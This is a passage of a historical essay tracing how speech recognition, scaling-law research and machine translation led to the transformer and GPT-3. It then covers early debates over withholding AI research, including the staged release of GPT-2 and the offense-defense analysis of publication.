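A year later, *Deep Speech 2* (Amodei, Anubhai et al., 2015) described a successor with up to 11 layers, which Baidu trained on 11,940 hours of English speech. With the number of parameters held at 38 million, going from five layers to nine cut the error rate on a development set from 14.4% to 9.5%. Deeper networks also depended less on the language model, which removed 48% of a shallow network's errors but only 36% of a deep one's. Amodei and colleagues suspected that the deeper network had learned more of the language from its transcripts. Baidu then built a Mandarin recogniser by changing little except the output, which now covered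 about 6,000 characters.

### Training one network on many chips

Training Deep Speech 2 on one GPU would have taken three to six weeks. Baidu used 8 or 16 GPUs and finished in three to five days. *End-to-End Speech Recognition in English and Mandarin* (Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues, 2016), a shorter paper on the same system, traces GPU training from work with a single GPU in 2009 through Krizhevsky's use of two in 2012.

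The difficulty is communication between the chips. Each chip holds a copy of the network, processes its own share of the examples and computes a list of adjustments, one for every parameter. Before the next step, every chip needs the average of all the lists. If the chips send their lists to one central server, the server becomes a bottleneck because it has to receive a full list from each of them.

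Baidu wrote its own version of a method called ring all-reduce, which arranges N chips in a circle and cuts each list into N pieces:

1. Each chip passes one piece to its neighbour, which adds it to its own copy of that piece. After N − 1 rounds, every chip holds one piece with contributions from all the others.
2. The chips pass these finished pieces round the circle for another N − 1 rounds, until everyone has the whole list.

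Each chip sends a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the length of the list, where N is the number of chips. That is 1.5 times the length with 4 chips and 1.98 times with 128, so adding chips barely increases how much each one sends. On the 8 or 16 GPUs Baidu usually used, the full training process ran 2.5 times as fast with its code as with a standard library.

This engineering spread beyond speech. Baidu published an article and draft code in early 2017, and the ride-hailing company Uber built on them. Sergeev and Del Balso (2018) report in *Horovod* that Uber had been losing about half the capacity of 128 GPUs to communication. With the ring method, Uber reached 88% efficiency on two image networks. Uber released its software for free, and *Modern Distributed Data-Parallel Large-Scale Pre-training Strategies For NLP models* (2022) describes using it to pretrain a language model.

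Baidu probably brought this forward by months rather than years, because many other companies had the same problem. Patarasuk and Yuan had published the method in 2009, and Uber soon replaced Baidu's code with a faster version from the chipmaker Nvidia. In 2017, Facebook trained an image network in an hour on 256 GPUs.

### Amodei's question

Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined Baidu in late 2014 to work on speech recognition. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, he recalls experts telling him that the field still lacked the right algorithms. As a newcomer, he instead tried adding layers and data and training for longer, and the models kept improving. At first he wondered whether this was "just true for speech recognition systems". He says he became convinced that it also held for language only when he saw results from OpenAI's GPT-1, which he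 dates to 2017.

Amodei was recalling this about ten years later, and his company has invested heavily in scale, but documents from the time support his account. He remembers that he "didn't measure things precisely", yet the Deep Speech 2 paper has a table of error rates for different amounts of training data. The error was 29.2% with 120 hours of audio, 13.8% with 1,200 and 8.5% with 12,000. Amodei and colleagues summarised this as a fall of about 40% for every tenfold increase in data, which fits the second tenfold increase better than the first. Adam Coates, who directed the laboratory, told Y Combinator (2017) that it had started from the hypothesis that speech recognition mostly needed more scale, and that lessons from one domain kept transferring to others.

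Image recognition was another route to the idea that larger networks keep improving. Amodei says that Sutskever, one of the three people who built the 2012 ImageNet network, may have reached it first. Both men later worked at OpenAI, so the idea spread through researchers changing jobs as well as through papers.

### Baidu measures the pattern

Whether speech was a special case was something one could test, and Baidu did. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition on successively larger portions of each dataset, roughly doubling each time. They searched for the best network size at each step. The experiments took about 50 years of GPU time, and two of the team, Sharan Narang and Gregory Diamos, had worked on Deep Speech 2. In all four domains,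 error followed a power law:

ε(m) = α m^β

Here ε is the error on new examples, m is the amount of training data, α is a constant that depends on the task and the design, and β is a negative exponent that sets how fast the error falls. Hestness and colleagues found exponents between about −0.07 and −0.35, much closer to zero than the −0.5 or −1 that theory had predicted.

With an exponent of −0.1, ten times the data multiplies the error by 10^−0.1, or about 0.79, so an error of 20% becomes 15.9%. Another tenfold increase brings it to 12.6%. Halving the error takes 2^10, or 1,024, times as much data. The measured exponents vary by field, so the same increase in data reduces error by quite different amounts.

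| Domain | Exponent β | Fall in error from ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Language modelling, by word | −0.066 | 14% |
| Language modelling, by character | −0.094 | 19% |
| Translation | −0.128 | 26% |
| Speech recognition | −0.299 | 50% |
| Image classification (one guess) | −0.309 | 51% |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because "error" means cross-entropy for language models and the share of wrong answers for images. The exponent can also depend on how a single task is scored. Allowing five guesses per image instead of one produced an exponent of −0.49, which is outside the range that Hestness and colleagues gave.

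They also found that better designs lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. Two quite different kinds of language model, for example, had almost exactly the same exponent. This suggested that a laboratory could use less computing by comparing designs on small datasets and scaling up only the best one. The small datasets still had to be large enough, because image networks did no better than guessing with fewer than about 25 pictures per category. With more data, the curve must eventually flatten, since some recordings are unintelligible and some labels are wrong, but none of the four real tasks had reached that point.

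The paper answered Amodei's question fairly well by showing that speech was not peculiar. But it did not suggest that language models were the way to general AI. Language had the shallowest curves of the four domains, and Hestness and colleagues concluded that language models would need far more data to improve much. A reader using that table to choose where to invest would have picked images or speech. However, nobody has to label text, an advantage the exponent leaves out, and OpenAI and others later extended the same kind of curve much further with language models.

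This work is an awkward case for deciding what to publish. Baidu released no dangerous system and presented the work as a guide to better products and computers, but it also gave every competitor a way to estimate how much improvement to expect from a given amount of data.

### Transcripts as training data

Speech recognisers later helped general AI more directly, by turning recordings into text. Baidu was already doing this on a small scale. It used an existing recogniser to match long recordings to rough transcripts, cut them into short clips and discard the bad matches, which reduced errors in that training material from 17% to 5%. But in 2012 even Google's deep network got nearly half the words in YouTube videos wrong, and a language model would have learned little from such text.

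OpenAI's Whisper, released in September 2022, was good enough. OpenAI had trained it on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio from the internet, about 57 times as much as Baidu's English collection. In April 2024 The New York Times reported that OpenAI had run short of good English text in late 2021 and that its researchers had built Whisper to get more. According to the Times, a team then transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. The Times relied on unnamed sources, and OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gave no details of the training data, so the account is plausible but unconfirmed.

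The amount of text is also small. At 150 words a minute, a million hours of talk comes to about 9 billion words, less than 1% of the trillions that Amodei mentions as available for training. The transcripts would have been useful more for the kind of language they contain, since people explain and argue differently aloud than in writing. If the report is right, the narrow application gave the general one a finished recogniser rather than a new method. OpenAI published Whisper's weights, so other developers with a stock of recordings could use it in the same way.

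## 2014–2020: machine translation produces the design of general models

While Baidu's engineers were turning the speech recogniser into a single network, other researchers were doing the same for machine translation. The leading translation systems of 2014 still followed the statistical approach that IBM's group had begun, with many small components that engineers tuned separately. The first neural translators were simpler but did badly on long sentences. Attention, the method that solved this problem, later became the core of most general AI models.

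### A whole sentence in one vector

A neural translator had two halves, an encoder for the source sentence and a decoder that produced the translation. Both were usually recurrent networks, which take in one word at a time and keep a running summary. The summary is a vector, or list of numbers, and the network updates it at each word:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current word, hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, and f is a calculation the network learns. After the last word, the decoder had to produce the whole translation from the final summary. This summary was a vector of fixed length, so a fifty-word sentence had to fit into the same space as a five-word one.

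In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the vector summarizing the source sentence was the bottleneck. They trained a standard network that summarized each sentence in 1,000 numbers and gave it a long sentence about a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The network translated the first half well but ended with the French for "based on his state of health".

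### Attention

Their solution was to keep a vector for every source word and let the decoder use a different mixture of them at each step:

1. The encoder produces a vector hⱼ for each source word j. It goes through the sentence in both directions, so the vector also reflects the neighbouring words.
2. Before output word i, a small network compares the decoder's current state with each hⱼ and gives a score eᵢⱼ for how relevant that source word is.
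3. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ).
4. The decoder receives the weighted average cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ and uses it to choose the next word.

This mechanism is called attention. Training adjusts the scores along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to label which English word matches which French one. The weights can also cover several words at once. For example, to translate "the man" as "l'homme", the network needs to use "man" to choose the right French word for "the".

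Translation researchers usually measure quality by BLEU, a score out of 100 based on how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. On English to French, attention raised the network's score from 17.8 to 26.8, still below the established statistical system's 33.3. With longer training, the attention network outscored that system, 36.2 to 35.6, but only on sentences without rare words, because its vocabulary was limited to 30,000 words in each language.

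Alex Graves had used similar attention weights in 2013 for another narrow application, generating handwriting. His weights could only move forwards through the text, but translation often requires reordering words.

Attention requires the network to compute a score for every pair of source and output words, or 900 scores for a 30-word sentence with a 30-word translation. Bahdanau and colleagues thought this acceptable for translation, where most sentences have 15 to 40 words, but wrote that it "may limit the applicability" of the method to other tasks.

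### The transformer

The 2014 translator still used recurrent networks. Three years later, in *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed them and built a translator almost entirely from attention. The eight researchers, nearly all at Google, called it the transformer. Its main new component was self-attention, which updates each word's vector using the other words in the sentence. With a pronoun such as "it", the deeper layers can add information about what the pronoun refers to to its vector, as *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) explains.

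The network multiplies each word's vector by three learned tables of numbers, which gives the word a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and the values are what the layer averages:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words, one row per word. QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key (multiply the matching entries and add them up), and dₖ is the number of entries in a key. Without the division by √dₖ, long vectors would produce very large scores. Softmax would then give nearly all the weight to one word, and training could hardly change that weighting.

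Take the phrase "steep river bank", with invented numbers and four entries per key. The query for "bank" is (1, 0, 2, 1).

| Word | Key | Dot product with query | Divided by √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| steep | (1, 2, −1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| river | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (4, 0) |
| bank | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (2, 2) |

The weights are e⁰ = 1, e² = 7.39 and e¹ = 2.72, each divided by their total of 11.11. The new vector for "bank" is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (4, 0) + 0.24 × (2, 2), or about (3.2, 0.5). If the first number stood for water and the second for money, "bank" would have shifted from evenly balanced to mostly water. The numbers in a real network seldom have such clear meanings.

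The transformer performs this calculation eight times in parallel in each layer, with different learned tables, and stacks six layers in each half. A weighted average ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would look the same. Vaswani and colleagues solved this by adding a pattern of numbers to each word's vector to mark the word's position.

The decoder also blocks attention to later words by setting their scores to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. Each prediction then depends only on the words before it. Without the encoder, such a decoder is a language model in the sense Jelinek's group used in the 1970s.

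### What the 2017 paper tested

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base version in 12 hours and a big version in three and a half days, both on one machine with eight graphics chips. They compared both versions with earlier systems on two standard translation tests. Training compute is given in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| System | BLEU, English–German | BLEU, English–French | Training cost, German | Training cost, French |
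|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.9 | 23 | 140 |
| Convolutional system | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 | 150 |
| Several convolutional networks combined | 26.4 | 41.3 | 77 | 1,200 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 | 23 |

The base version beat every earlier system on German with a small fraction of the computation, but did worse than them on French. The big version did best on both languages, and on French it used about a fiftieth of the computation of the combined convolutional networks.

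Besides translation, "Attention Is All You Need" tested the transformer only on parsing, which means dividing an English sentence into its nested grammatical phrases. Trained on 40,000 sentences, with little tuning, the transformer scored 91.3, against 91.7 for the best specialised parser trained on the same data. With 17 million more sentences it scored 92.7, against 93.3 for the best parser of any kind. These results were good evidence that the design could do more than translate, though each task needed a separate network.

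Vaswani and colleagues correctly expected the transformer to spread to other kinds of data, and planned to apply it to other tasks, including ones with images, audio and video. They also wanted to restrict attention to nearby positions so that the transformer could handle very long inputs, and to make it less dependent on producing output one word at a time. They did not mention training it on ordinary text without translations, making it hundreds of times larger or getting one network to do many jobs. They had noticed that bigger versions translated better, but the biggest had only 213 million parameters.

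One technical choice in "Attention Is All You Need" shows how firmly the work was focused on translation. The researchers trained the network to be slightly less sure of its answers, which made its perplexity worse (4.92 instead of 4.67) but raised its BLEU score from 25.3 to 25.8. This was sensible for a translation system, but the developers of general models would soon care far more about perplexity than BLEU.

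### Why the design spread

A recurrent network cannot process the hundredth word until it has finished the ninety-ninth, so most of a graphics chip's parallel units go unused. Yamamoto (2023), in *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology*, compares attention to treating the text in memory as an image, with every part available at once. A transformer can be trained to predict every word of a passage simultaneously because the correct output is already known, but it still has to generate new text one word at a time.

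Self-attention also makes the distance between words matter less. In a recurrent network, information from the first word has to persist through 99 updates to affect the hundredth, whereas self-attention connects the two directly. The drawback is the amount of computation, which had worried Bahdanau and colleagues, because doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of pairs of words. A typical sentence is short enough that this takes little computation. In a layer with vectors of 512 numbers, self-attention needs fewer operations than a recurrent layer until the text passes about 512 words.

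Very little in the transformer is specific to translation, since it takes in one list of vectors and puts out another. The division into encoder and decoder comes from translation, but language models could drop the encoder.

### GPT and GPT-2

OpenAI did this in 2018 with its first GPT (generative pre-trained transformer). Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, took the decoder-only form from a Google project that generated Wikipedia articles. They trained it on about 7,000 unpublished books to maximise

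Σ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁)

where each u is a token, meaning a word or piece of a word. The task is the same as for IBM's trigram model, except that GPT could use up to 512 tokens instead of two words.

GPT could not yet do much without fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples of a single task, such as answering exam questions or judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. After fine-tuning, it had the best result on 9 of 12 datasets, often beating networks designed for the task. Without the initial training on books, its average score fell by nearly 15 points. Radford and colleagues presented the method mainly as a way to reduce the need for labelled examples.

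A year later, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) described existing systems as "narrow experts" and wanted "competent generalists" instead. They argued that a task can itself be written in words. If a web page gives an English sentence followed by its French translation, a model that predicts the French well has translated the English. With enough varied text, next-word prediction would include translating, summarising and answering questions, without anyone labelling these as tasks.

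The GPT-2 paper, "Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners", credits part of its inspiration to a model trained to generate Wikipedia articles, which had also learned to translate names between languages. It cites a 1980 paper by Jelinek and Mercer for its formula for the probability of a text. Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build one of the first neural translators, was an author of all three GPT papers from 2018 to 2020.

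GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. OpenAI at first withheld the largest version. The model had the best results on seven of eight language-modelling tests without any training on them, but it was mostly poor at tasks such as summarizing and translating. Its summaries of news articles scored barely above three sentences picked at random. It scored 11.5 BLEU translating from French to English and only 5 from English to French, which was slightly worse than replacing each word using a dictionary. But Radford and colleagues had tried to remove all the pages that were not in English, and only 10 megabytes of French had remained, about a five-hundredth of what such research normally used.

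Amodei, one of the GPT-2 paper's authors, recalled in *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023) that some people saw a bot that translated really badly, while his team saw a system that had learned to translate from a few examples in its input and would probably get better with size. He gave this account after his team's prediction had proved right, which makes the prediction look more obvious than it was. Judged only by its 2019 scores, GPT-2 was a bad translator, and its developers called its performance on such tasks far from usable.

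### Scaling laws and GPT-3

The case for a larger model became much stronger in January 2020. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, not counting those that encode the vocabulary. Like Baidu in 2017, they found power laws. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss (the cross-entropy on new text) followed

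L(N) = (N꜀ / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters and N꜀ is a constant. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84. When they increased compute and divided it in the best way between model size and data, the exponent was 0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. These are small steps, but they saw no sign of the trend ending. The loss on books and Wikipedia also fell in parallel with the loss on the web text used for training.

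Their results also implied that with ten times the compute, a developer should make the model about five times larger and use only about twice as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) connects this advice with the decision to build models as large as GPT-3. The advice later changed, and in 2023 Amodei described increasing the model and the data equally, by about 3.2 times each.

GPT-3 followed in May 2020, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). It kept GPT-2's design almost unchanged, except that some layers restricted attention to nearby tokens to save computation.

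| Model | Parameters | Layers | Longest input (tokens) | How it received a task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 117 million | 12 | 512 | Further training for each task |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1.5 billion | 48 | 1,024 | Text in its input |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 96 | 2,048 | Instructions or examples in its input |

Perplexity on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of English text, was 65.9 for a model the size of the first GPT, 35.8 for GPT-2 and 20.5 for GPT-3.

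The larger change was how people could use GPT-3. In the zero-shot setting, a user gives the model only an instruction in ordinary words. In the one-shot setting, the user adds one worked example, and in the few-shot setting, as many as fit in the model's input, usually 10 to 100. The model then continues the text. None of its parameters change, so the same network can translate for one person and unscramble words for the next.

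On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. With several examples, it beat systems fine-tuned for the test, including one that could look up documents. Its score for translating French to English rose from 21.2 BLEU with no examples to 39.2 BLEU with 64 examples.

Size seems to have been essential to few-shot learning. In one test, a model must supply the missing last word of a passage. Examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76% to 86% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points. Other researchers had recently cited slow progress on this test to argue against building larger models. The GPT-3 team left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training.

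GPT-3 still performed poorly on many tasks. It did no better than chance at judging whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences. Its English-to-French translations scored 32.6 BLEU, roughly nine points below the 2017 transformer, which had used about 1/14,000 of the training compute. The narrow system was the better choice for anyone who only wanted French translations. GPT-3 was valuable because it could be used for translation and the other tests without having been built for any of them.

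### Would another design have worked?

Most of the gains may have come from scale, and the transformer may just have been the design available at the time. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay written in response to GPT-3, calls the model a "magnificently obsolete architecture" and suggests that very large networks may not need complicated attention at all. Some evidence supports this. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model with 6 wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Baidu's power laws had also held for speech and image networks that were not transformers.

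Another design could have taken the transformer's place only if its loss had kept falling at a similar rate as compute increased. More compute could have made up for a loss that was higher by a constant percentage. With a compute exponent of 0.050, offsetting a 5% higher loss takes 1.05^20, or about 2.7 times the compute, and offsetting a 10% higher loss takes 6.7 times. If the other design had a smaller exponent than the transformer, the gap would have widened with every increase in scale.

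The other design would also have had to make good use of distant text, and recurrent networks seem to fail at this. Kaplan and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard recurrent design. The LSTMs predicted words near the start of a passage equally well but fell behind on later ones. Few-shot learning depends on using examples that appeared much earlier in the input, so a giant LSTM might have written fluent text and still been poor at picking up new tasks. In 2018, Radford and colleagues found that replacing GPT's transformer with an LSTM lowered its average score by 5.6 points. The comparison favored the transformer, which had twelve layers to the LSTM's one, but the drop was still much smaller than the drop from skipping pretraining.

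Finally, the design would have had to run efficiently on graphics chips, or nobody could have afforded to train it at scale. This also counts against recurrent networks, but not against convolutional ones, which process a whole text in parallel, as transformers do. The convolutional translator of 2017 scored about three BLEU points lower than the big transformer on English-to-German translation and took less than half as much computation to train. It was probably the best alternative at the time, though it needed several layers to connect distant words. Nobody trained one at the size of GPT-3, so we don't know whether it would have matched the transformer at that scale.

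General language models would probably have arrived without the transformer, but later or at greater expense. That would make the 2017 paper less important, but not translation research, because the convolutional alternative was also designed for translation. If Google had kept the transformer secret, other groups would still have had Bahdanau's attention mechanism, several parallel designs and a strong commercial reason to combine them. Instead, Google published the paper and the code, and within about a year OpenAI had built the first GPT on the design.

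## 2015–2022: the first attempts to hold AI research back

Google followed the custom of the field when it published the transformer in 2017. Researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest methods at conferences, sometimes with the code. But a few people who expected AI to become far more powerful were already asking whether the custom should continue, and over the next few years several organisations tried sharing less.

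### Bostrom on openness

When the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he knew of no academic work on the question. By openness he meant putting code in the public domain and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He thought this was mostly good in the short run, because copying an algorithm costs almost nothing and publication lets more people benefit from it. The effect over several years is harder to judge. A law or norm requiring every company to publish could reduce investment, since companies earn less from ideas they must share. But a single laboratory that chose to publish more would probably speed up progress. It would also hire more easily, because able young researchers want to show their work to future employers.

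Bostrom's long-term worry was a race between developers. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so the leader's margin shrinks. Suppose a developer needs six months to make a very advanced system safe after the rest of it works. A developer with a year's lead can take that time, but one with a month's lead would fall behind a less careful rival. A safety mechanism that made the system a hundred times slower would create the same difficulty.

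A close race also has the advantage of making it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI. Elon Musk gave this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Bostrom did not settle whether openness was good on balance, though he favoured sharing safety techniques and letting outsiders scrutinise developers' plans. Krakovna (2016) noted in *Clopen AI* that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness too, and she thought the fear of concentrated power was justified.

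Bostrom also considered exceptions for dangerous applications, noting that he had heard nobody call for the release of code for autonomous weapons. But he pointed out that basic research is usually not specific to an application. When it succeeds, it produces techniques that people can use almost anywhere. A laboratory could withhold the software for a weapon, but if it published the attention mechanism, it could not limit its use to translation.

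### OpenAI and MIRI plan to publish less

OpenAI started in December 2015, and its founders had reservations about openness from the beginning. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* shows that Sam Altman proposed in November 2015 that the board would have to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. In January 2016, somebody sent Elon Musk an essay arguing that making AI open was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever replied that once they were nearer to building AI, it would "make sense to start being less open". He thought it was fine to eventually stop sharing the science, but right to share everything for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk agreed.

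OpenAI (2024) published this exchange to defend itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so it had an interest in what it chose to release. However, the company had already announced much the same plan in its 2018 charter, which said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its "traditional publishing". The charter did not explain how OpenAI would decide which research to withhold. The software developer Simon Willison compared versions of OpenAI's mission statement and found that, also in 2018, it deleted a line about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly.

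The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit working on the theory of making advanced AI do what people intend, went further in November 2018. In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, its executive director, Nate Soares, announced that most results would stay internal unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Some of the reasons were practical. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and Soares doubted that outsiders got much from them.

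MIRI also could not tell which of its ideas would help others build more capable AI. Soares gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates a lower and an upper limit for each result instead of a single number. It tracks rounding errors but does not make computers faster, so a safety idea of this kind would be harmless to publish. Probability theory cannot itself recognise a picture of a cat, but the people who developed machine learning relied on it heavily. A new safety idea might resemble either one, and Soares thought it very hard to predict what would follow from it in five or ten years.

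He reported that researchers thought more freely at closed retreats because they no longer had to check each idea for possible side effects before mentioning it. He also admitted that secrecy would make it harder to work with sympathetic researchers elsewhere. Axios reported in *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy was useful at least as evidence of what such secrecy does.

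MIRI's policy was a reasonable response to not knowing where an idea will lead, but it meant withholding nearly everything. That was workable for a small charity whose work few engineers used. Under the same policy, Google's translation researchers would have had to stop publishing, and by Bostrom's account many of the best would then have worked elsewhere.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI first acted on its charter on February 14, 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could attempt translation and other tasks without separate training for each. OpenAI released a paper, the code for generating text and the smallest of four versions of the model. It withheld the larger models, the training data and the training code.

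OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive social media posts, and spam or phishing messages. OpenAI called its release decision an experiment and was not sure it was right. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences. OpenAI also conceded that the methods were central to AI research, so nobody could control such work "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". It had noticed the spillover problem, but its release plan dealt only with misuse of the model's text.

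In May the company adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while watching what people did with the smaller ones.

| 2019 | Largest version released (parameters) | Released alongside it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A standard legal agreement for sharing models with partners |
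| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's text |

Four universities and institutes studied the unreleased versions in the meantime. Cornell researchers asked people how credible they found the model's text. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that 72% of one group judged the model's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out the better samples. By November the average credibility scores were 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI took the small difference between the last two scores as a reason to release the largest model.

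Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and anarchism. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but the company had estimated that a practical detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. On a website where people write a million posts a day, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of them would flag 10,000 a day, compared with 100 at an error rate of 0.01%.

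Misuse was hard to find. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Some users talked about misusing GPT-2, but they seemed to understand little about the technology, and the talk had died down by May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the talk to press coverage of the announcement, so OpenAI's warning may have created much of the interest it was monitoring. OpenAI could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. In November, its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

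By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Gokaslan and Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, went ahead. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues publicly released the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model before OpenAI had released its own. So for the last part of the nine months, OpenAI was withholding a model when people could already download a similar one.

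### Critics and defenders

Many prominent researchers objected to OpenAI withholding GPT-2. Zachary Lipton suggested that doing so was either futile or a way to create hype, according to Whittlestone and Ovadya's *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (2019). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, left open whether the model should have been released but criticised OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up. VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat to society* pointed out that outsiders could not fully check the results. The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release and listed several models that were already public, including the one that GPT-2 scaled up. Gokaslan compared the delay with computer security, where people who find a flaw often wait only about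 a month before publishing it.

The defenders replied that convincing fake text had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not continue sustainably unless developers considered how others might misuse their models. Even a temporary delay could be useful, since it gave people time to prepare. Within months, two other groups had published models that let users direct the text with a title or other labels, which gave the defenders a good answer to the objection that GPT-2's output was too hard to steer to be dangerous. Several developers had also copied OpenAI's caution, including Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a model for generating fake news, so a norm of caution looked possible.

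Whittlestone and Ovadya trace such disagreements to beliefs about how large the risks are, whether restricting a release works, and whether stronger systems will soon make rules necessary. The critics were mostly right that the restriction wouldn't work, because two students undid it. In *Our principles* (2026), Altman called the original worry "misplaced" in retrospect. But much stronger models followed, as the defenders had expected, and Altman says the episode taught OpenAI to release its systems gradually.

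Gradual release also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Both sides of the GPT-2 dispute borrowed their ideas from computer security. OpenAI called its plan "responsible disclosure", the security researchers' term for telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Grover's developers said that studying an attack helps people defend against it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether that reasoning holds for AI.

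"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) compares how much a publication helps people who want to do harm with how much it helps people who want to prevent it. A publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill or resources to use it. It helps most the attackers who could use the knowledge but would not otherwise have it. Suppose 100 groups want to misuse a text generator. If 10 could build one themselves and 50 could not operate one even with the weights, releasing the weights helps the other 40. A paper without the weights might help only five, who can train a model from a description but would not have thought of the method.

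Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the problem, an effective defence exists, and that defence can spread quickly and cheaply. Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison gives very different results for a software flaw and a text generator.

| | Flaw in a program | Text generator |
|---|---|---|
| Would attackers get the knowledge anyway? | Quite likely, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries | Some governments might, but many other groups lack the skills or compute |
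| Would defenders get it anyway? | Perhaps not, since a program can have many hidden flaws | Often, because large internet companies employ many AI researchers |
| Is there a good defence? | Usually a patch, often within weeks | Only partly, because detectors make mistakes and attackers can train models to evade them |
| How does the defence spread? | Automatic updates | Many people and websites have to change how they judge text |

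The main difference is that a software company can fix a flaw in its code and send the correction to all its customers. A text generator exploits people's habit of assuming that fluent writing comes from a person, which no software update can correct. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognising people by their voices is too useful to give up, and a system that checked every call for fake speech would require surveillance and would sometimes flag real callers.

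They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. Their framework leaves out other benefits of publishing, such as scientific progress, and doesn't measure the size of the harm. With GPT-2, attackers may well have had the advantage and still done very little damage.

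Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. If every laboratory reasons this way, nobody holds anything back. They wanted researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make.

### Reviews and impact statements

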